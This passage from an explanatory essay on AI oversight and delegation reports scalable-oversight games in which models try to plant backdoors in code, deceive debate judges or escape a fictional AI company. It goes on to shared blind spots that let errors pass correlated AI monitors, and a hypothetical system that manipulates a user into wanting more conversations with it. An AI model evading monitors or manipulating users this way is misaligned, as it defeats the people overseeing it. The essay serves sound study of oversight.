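| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Oversight succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers, who vote to remove suspects | 13.5 |
| Debate | Win over a judge while another Houdini argues the opposite | 51.7 |
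| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Escape from an imaginary AI company within five months | 9.4 |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Still, judges in the main debate experiment improved with general ability while debaters did not, and Wargames showed the same pattern. In games like these, oversight of a model by another of equal ability should get easier as models improve.

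These percentages are rough, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and extrapolated from the trends to longer chains. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10 per cent seems to depend on extending the trend to stronger models. The Houdinis had also been told to misbehave, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping.

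### How errors add up

Suppose the Guard is rated 200 points above a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating in the game. People want to use a system they trust to oversee one that is 500 points stronger. If they do this in one step, the Guard is 300 points behind and succeeds 15 per cent of the time.

If they add a system halfway between the two, each Guard is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43 per cent of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 per cent. Adding more steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail:

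| Steps | Guard's rating compared with Houdini's | Success at each step (%) | Success at every step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 behind | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 50 behind | 43 | 18 |
| 3 | 33 ahead | 55 | 16 |
| 4 | 75 ahead | 61 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 ahead | 70 | 3 |

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that how one step turns out doesn't affect the odds at the next. Engels and colleagues accept that this may be false, and that the true overall chance could be lower or higher than the formula suggests. It would be lower if, for example, a Guard passed a system with a slight bias that made it a worse Guard at the next step. It would be higher if the steps tended to fail in the same circumstances. If two steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, both succeed 81 per cent of the time when they are independent, and 90 per cent of the time when they always fail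 together.

Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each generation brought a 5 per cent risk of losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after 14 generations.

### If the first overseer is unsound

The calculation assumes that the first Guard is trustworthy. If that Guard has a hidden fault, such as overlooking a certain kind of harm, it may approve a second system with the same fault, which may then approve a third. Critics of nested oversight therefore expect each system to be at most as sound as the one that supervised it, and probably a little less sound.

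Supporters reply that the next generation could be better. A more capable overseer can think of more situations in which its successor might misbehave, and developers can train the successor on them. This should help with faults the overseer recognises, but not if the overseer has the same fault, or has aims of its own and prefers a successor that shares them. People should therefore focus their own checking on the first system, which is also the weakest and probably the easiest to understand.

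### Shared blind spots

An overseer with no hidden aim may still make the same mistakes as the system it checks, because AI models tend to make similar errors, especially the more capable ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different kind of network may not be enough to prevent it.

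*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and a cheaper kind of AI judge mark work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. Both may have learned similar habits or read the criteria too literally. Some of the supposed errors may also have come from disagreement among the people whose marks served as the right answers.

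Looking inside the models doesn't remove the problem. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Two models both answered that a false claim was true in 13.3 per cent of cases, and their probes both made that mistake in 9.1 per cent. The rate was lower because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the answers.

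A second automatic check adds less when it tends to miss the same things as the first. If two checks each miss 11 per cent of dangerous commands and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about 5.1 per cent will get past both, roughly four times as many as if the errors were independent. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence".

### When AI builds its own checkers

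Claude helped produce the Riemann proof, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run checks on it. Claude also wrote con-leche, the checker that took just over three minutes. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote it under Breitner's close supervision and also produced a proof that con-leche accepts only consistent mathematics. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so people trust con-leche partly because of that kernel, and then use con-leche to catch the kernel's mistakes.

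This circularity is fairly harmless. If the official kernel had wrongly accepted the proof about con-leche, con-leche might accept some false theorems. But a false theorem would still have to get past the official kernel and checkers such as nanoda that don't depend on Claude's work. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. Anyone who distrusts all of them can write another and run it on the same file.

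Circularity is harder to avoid when the checking depends on judgement. Suppose one model writes the definition of a harmful action, labels the examples used to train a classifier, and then reviews the classifier's decisions. If the model's idea of harm is wrong, the definition, the classifier and the review will be consistent with one another but wrong. People can discover the error only by comparing the decisions with something the model didn't produce, such as customer complaints or the judgement of people who have closely examined a few cases.

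### Compared with tired people

Imperfect AI reviewers can still be worth using, because people are often worse. Anthropic's automatic check, for example, stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent evading the check would try to disguise its commands.

AI reviewers are especially useful when people can confirm the reviewers' findings. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with help from AI models. A mathematician can check whether each problem is real by turning to the relevant page.

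If an AI reviewer reports no problems, it gives people nothing specific to check, so they have to trust its approvals much more than its objections. They can plant faults to measure how often it wrongly approves something, and an AI reviewer can go through thousands without getting tired. But planted faults include only the kinds that somebody has thought of. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a company would need to repeat the test whenever it adopted a new model.

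## Where must delegation stop?

However much of the checking a company gives to machines, someone has to decide what the machines should check for, just as mathematicians had to agree on the line that states the Riemann hypothesis. People could hand over most of this decision too, by letting an AI system propose the tests and approving them without much thought. Philosophers, lawyers and AI developers have suggested several places where delegation has to stop. Some argue that people can't hand over certain decisions even if they try, and others argue that they can but shouldn't.

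### Accepting advice is a judgement

In a 1945 lecture, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student could leave to join the Free French in England or stay with his mother, who had already lost one son. Sartre pointed out that asking someone else would not spare the student the choice. The student could have gone to a priest, but some priests backed the resistance and others the occupiers, so by choosing a priest he would largely have chosen the advice.

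The same goes for any adviser. Anyone who delegates still makes at least one judgement themselves, because they have to decide whether this adviser is worth following on this question. If they ask a second adviser whether to trust the first, they have to decide whether to trust the second. A rule such as "follow the AI on medical questions" doesn't remove the need for judgement, because someone must judge whether a question is medical. Immanuel Kant noticed in 1781 that a rule for applying rules would need another rule for applying it.

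A single judgement may provide very little oversight, though. Someone who decides once to accept whatever an AI system recommends has exercised judgement, but the system could then recommend anything. A manager who handles 200 recommendations a day and refuses one in a thousand conveys only about two bits of information a day through those decisions.

Judging people by how often they refuse recommendations can be unfair to a careful person with a good adviser. Someone might accept every recommendation for a year because they were all sound, and still be exercising judgement if they would have refused a bad one. Nobody can tell this person from a careless one until a bad recommendation arrives or someone plants one as a test.

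People can't easily tell which of the two they are. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then asked them whether it would be right. The advice swayed their answers even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have given the same answer without it.

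### Choosing what to aim at

A route planner can find the fastest or prettiest road only after someone has told it where they are going and which they prefer. To choose the destination as well, it needs a further aim, such as finding somewhere warm within a day's drive. On this argument, people can never delegate all their aims, because an adviser can choose one aim only on the basis of another.

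Chin and colleagues count setting goals as part of control, and they describe several ways of losing that ability. For example, the members of a group may no longer be able to come together to choose a goal, or a person may keep setting self-defeating goals.

But people have never formed their aims alone. Suppose a woman retires and asks an AI system what to do with her time. Her only aim is to live well, which rules out very little. The system suggests restoring old clocks, and three years later she cares about clocks more than almost anything. If a neighbour had suggested it, nobody would deny that the aim was hers, so it would be odd to deny it because the suggestion came from a machine.

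An adviser can evidently supply nearly all the content of an aim, but the woman could still try clocks, find them dull and give them up. The argument therefore holds in a narrower form, that people can take their aims from an adviser if they can later reject them because of experience the adviser doesn't control. If developers reward a system when its users are satisfied, it could remove even that ability by persuading her to want whatever is easiest to supply, such as more conversations with it. She would then truthfully report that she was satisfied.

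Some people would give AI systems an aim and let them work out what it means. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein said on a podcast by the research organisation Forethought that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He leans towards telling the systems to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge. A person would still have chosen the instruction, but the outcome would depend almost entirely on how the systems interpreted "good".

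### Taking someone's word on right and wrong

Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but many would find it odd to accept that eating animals is wrong just because the friend said so, without asking for reasons. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls such a bare verdict "pure moral testimony". Moral advice differs because the recipient weighs it and may reject it.

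Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring to others, but argues that they still lack moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a remark was unkind can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and work out whether a slightly different remark would also have been unkind. People develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

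Sarah McGrath also thinks pure moral deference is odd, partly because people should understand why their moral judgements are true. She thinks this oddness is a puzzle for anyone who believes in objective moral facts. If there are such facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should seem as ordinary as deferring to a chemist.

Paulina Sliwa argues that deference itself isn't the problem, and that something else is wrong in many of the examples that make it look bad. The person may not know that killing innocent people is wrong, which is alarming however they find out. Or the question may be so disputed, like the one about eating meat, that nobody can identify a reliable person to ask. One of her own examples, quoted in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, is more ordinary. Tom and Sara are planning their wedding. Sara's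 family has offered what it can afford, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier family for more. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to someone with better moral judgement can be admirable and even required. Suppose a voter has supported ten wars and come to regret six, while a friend misjudged only one. If the voter relies on her own judgement about the next war because she wants to exercise her moral understanding, other people will bear the risk.

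Hills accepts something close to this for people who fall short of the ideal. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine and stop, but somebody who can't stop after one shouldn't try to copy them. Similarly, some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. So Hills and Enoch disagree less in practice than in theory.

Enoch's argument depends on knowing whose judgement is better, which is harder to establish for wars than for eclipses. The voter used her own later opinion of the wars to decide when her friend had been right. An AI system's moral record would likewise depend on the moral judgement of whoever scored it. A model's moral mistakes would reach all its users, whereas Tom and Sara's friend can mislead only a few couples.

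On the other hand, an AI system will give reasons whenever someone asks, so its users seldom have to accept an answer without them. Users can also test their own understanding against Hills's list of abilities. For example, a hospital manager might take an AI system's advice to tell a patient about a harmless mistake, then try to decide the next case before asking the system. If the next patient is dying and has asked for no more bad news, and the manager has no idea what to do, the manager probably didn't understand the first answer.

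### Philosophical questions

Wei Dai, who objected that people can't put into words all the knowledge they use, also argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that a powerful AI system guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of the future's potential value. One of Dai's examples is whether insects and simple learning programs deserve moral concern. A civilisation could get this wrong for a thousand years without anything revealing the mistake.

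A proof can end an argument in mathematics, but philosophers have argued about some questions for thousands of years. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may keep changing the answer on its screen. Even if it eventually settles on the right answer, nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is final.

Developers might train an AI system to imitate good philosophers. According to Dai, philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change in outlook, which alters how they do the first two. A model may learn from examples how to evaluate arguments, but there are few good examples of new ideas, and nobody can observe the changes in outlook. Unless the developers understood what good philosophical reasoning consists of, they couldn't know whether the system would reach the same answers as the philosophers.

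*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* makes the point with the image generators of the time, which often drew hands with six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers could measure their progress, and the hands soon improved. People can't see what is wrong with an answer about insects just by glancing at it. Dai's claim is that people don't know what to check, not that machines can't do philosophy.

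One commenter suggested building a series of better models and trusting them once they agreed with one another and with people given time to reflect. Dai replied that all of them might fail on a class of questions nobody had thought to test. Another commenter saw nothing special about philosophy, since a bad economic policy that looks good can also fool raters. Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

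Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical skill, so developers may be able to reproduce whatever gives people such knowledge.

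He describes two ways to try. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning rather than their conclusions, and the best systems grade the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. In the second, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers train several systems to reason by different principles, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. They test the systems on questions with answers that people can check, such as forecasts, and then ask the one that did best the philosophical questions.

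Bentham's Bulldog admits that either scheme could fail. A perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions, whereas success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. Bentham's Bulldog thus comes close to conceding Dai's point, because both schemes assume a standard of good reasoning that nobody has shown to work for ethics.

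Leaving the questions to people isn't obviously safer, since Aristotle, as able a philosopher as any, defended slavery. Dai would like the best philosophers and AI researchers to work on such problems somewhere safe, without time pressure and with the freedom to delegate further. AI systems could contribute arguments to that work. The main thing to avoid is acting on an answer in a way that prevents anyone from revising it.

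### Who answers for the result?

A court can't try an autonomous weapon for destroying an ambulance. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of the idea from earlier work on moral responsibility. On this account, a person is responsible for an act only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A commander can be held responsible for launching the weapon if they understood what it could do and could have held it back because of the ambulance.

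People want someone to be answerable, partly because those with something to lose take more care and partly because victims are owed an explanation. But making a person answerable doesn't give them control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly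 always works, which people are known to do badly.

It can be hard to say who should answer for what an agent does. One company may train the model, another build the agent and a third put it to work, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the EU's rules don't deal adequately with responsibility divided this way. Legislators could make one of the companies pay for any harm, even if nobody was careless, as many countries do with defective products. A company would then be answerable because it chose to use the agent and could have chosen not to, even if nobody approved each action. But no company can pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns, so compensation only works up to a point.

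### Acts that nobody can undo

If people can take back a delegation, they can afford to be wrong about it. Suppose a health service is considering an AI system that has a 90 per cent chance of saving £10 million a year and a 10 per cent chance of costing £50 million a year. Over 30 years, a contract that nobody can cancel is worth on average

0.9 × £300m − 0.1 × £1,500m = £120m.

If managers can cancel and would notice the problem after two years, they risk losing only £100 million, and the average rises to £260 million. If they would take 20 years to notice, the average is £170 million. The power to cancel is therefore worth most when someone can see that the arrangement has gone wrong.

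It also requires an alternative. The Polar Inuit were free to make kayaks after their epidemic but no longer knew how. A health service may have the right to cancel the system that plans its operating lists, but it can't use that right for long if it has dismissed everyone who could do the planning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that delegating doesn't by itself disempower people, since they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace what they delegated to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view, they become permanently disempowered only when they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

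There is sometimes reason to give up the power to revoke a delegation. Many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates because they don't trust themselves to resist cutting them before an election. A Forethought podcast discusses whether we should similarly "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, when we hand power to AI, so that we can't take it back. A future government might want to take it back to do something terrible. But a parliament can change the law on its central bank, and voters can replace the parliament. Odysseus, too, was tied up only until his ship had passed the Sirens, and he had told his crew when to release him.

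Delay can have irreversible effects too. If a health service waits five years to be sure about an AI system that finds tumours earlier, some patients will die who would have lived. Keeping irreversible decisions for people therefore means having someone compare the permanent effects of acting with those of waiting, rather than always choosing to wait.

### Many reasonable delegations

People might also lose control without making one large irreversible decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work, fight the wars and produce most of the ideas, firms and governments will have less reason to look after people, even if no law changes. In Chin and colleagues' summary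 of the argument, people could end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

A town council could gradually lose influence over planning after it starts using an AI system to draft its decisions. The drafts are good and the council saves money. Residents begin to write their objections with AI, so the council buys another system to summarise them. It doesn't replace planners who retire. Eventually, a councillor who doubts a recommendation can check it only by asking the system that made it. Neighbouring councils that kept their planners have had to raise taxes, which annoys their voters. Nobody voted to have AI take over the town's planning. If each of ten such steps left people with 90 per cent of the influence they had before, they would end up with about 35 per cent of their original influence.

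Some writers reply that people can't lose control they never had. No one directs the world economy now, and most people have little say in how their town develops. But workers can strike, customers can leave and taxpayers can vote a government out, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to shrink.

A more hopeful reply is that people would still own property and vote, and would have AI advisers to warn them. If the councillor's adviser is loyal, it can explain where ten reasonable steps will lead. This would help a lot when nobody sees what is happening, but less when a council sees the danger and would lose money by stopping alone. The councils would then have to agree to stop together. AI systems could help them negotiate, but some councils would gain by breaking the agreement.

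Adelstein isn't alarmed by the idea of handing power over to AI, and on the podcast he lists gradual disempowerment as one way it might happen. But in that case, nobody would have checked beforehand whether the systems were fit to decide.

Kulveit and colleagues are making a forecast, and nobody yet has a good measure of how much influence people keep. They propose developing one, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. As a small first step, the council could decide a few planning applications each year without the system to check whether it still can.

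### What the rules reserve for people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. When a system identifies someone remotely, such as by their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can make exceptions for the police and border authorities.

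The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, they may not cover most agents. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose falls in one of eight areas, such as justice or access to education. A coding agent would usually meet neither condition, even if it could wipe a company's database.

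EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In many of those cases, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and demand that a human review it.

A company might try to get round this right by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in a case about Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores. Schufa argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it to decide whether to lend. This is a sensible answer to the regress of judgement because it considers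 how much human judgement affected the outcome, not just whether there was any.

International rules on weapons are much less advanced. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a report by The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft the text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

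The negotiators will have to define human control. Liu and Xu find broad support for the ideal but no agreed definition. They propose grading authority by risk. AI systems could do routine work such as data entry alone, while a person would supervise them at moderate-risk tasks and make the final decision on weapons or surgery. It is difficult for a person to make that decision when seconds matter. Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The crew can still decide when to turn on automatic firing and in which direction the guns may fire.

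### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold this view or exactly what they believe. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

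Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to hand safety-critical decisions to AI once society had had time to adapt. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

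Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball had criticised what he calls the silent consensus, the belief within the industry that AI will inevitably take over running governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture at Harvard that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball presents these views as his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

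Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But he thought some of these uses might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adjust to losing jobs, and that there might need to be limits on using AI to build the next AI systems.

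*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that the CEO compared the question of handing over control to old arguments about autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him on this. Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the CEO's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

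In public, all these executives oppose letting AI govern, while their companies all sell systems that do more and more work on their own. Disagreements are harder to settle when a decision is both a task and an act of governing. Choosing which patient gets a donated kidney is a safety-critical decision that an AI system might make very well. It also involves deciding how to weigh a young patient against one who has waited longer, which societies have so far settled through public bodies. Amodei's distinction works here if people decide how much each factor counts and the system applies their decision, but not if the system decides that as well.

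Human agency has been one of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, since a revision on 29 October 2026. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and models are meant to serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. A model must therefore sometimes judge whether they are, and a company rather than a public body decides where the boundaries lie.

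### Decisions rare enough to make with care

A board that spends three working days on each decision can make about 70 a year. By the estimate given earlier, 50 busy coding agents would attempt that many irreversible actions in half an hour. People can't decide on every irreversible action themselves, but the board has time to decide which kinds of action an agent may take alone.

People also have time to choose the aims a system serves and what it may sacrifice for them, since these seldom need to change more than a few times a year. They have time to hire an AI adviser, review the contract after a trial, and make sure that someone could still do the work without it. Many of the philosophical questions can wait much longer, as long as nobody builds an answer into something permanent.

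Someone still has to notice which decisions deserve the board's time. The US Supreme Court hears about 60 cases a year out of several thousand requests. Most of the judges share a pool of clerks, who read the requests and recommend which to take, so even this deliberate body delegates much of the choice of which cases to hear. A company could have an AI system screen requests for its board in the same way, but it would then need to check some of the requests the system had turned down.

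There are too many moral judgements about individuals for the people in charge to make each one themselves. A welfare office decides thousands of claims a day, so senior officials can only write the policy and hear appeals. Appeals save officials a great deal of attention because the people affected notice the mistakes, but those people have to know that something is wrong and be able to prove it. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically by averaging people's yearly income, which was often wrong for anyone with irregular work. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people, and many paid money they didn't owe.

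The government stopped the averaging only in 2019 and later accepted that it had been unlawful. Officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would require a change in the law. Launching the scheme was a single decision, and nobody had to make it in a hurry.
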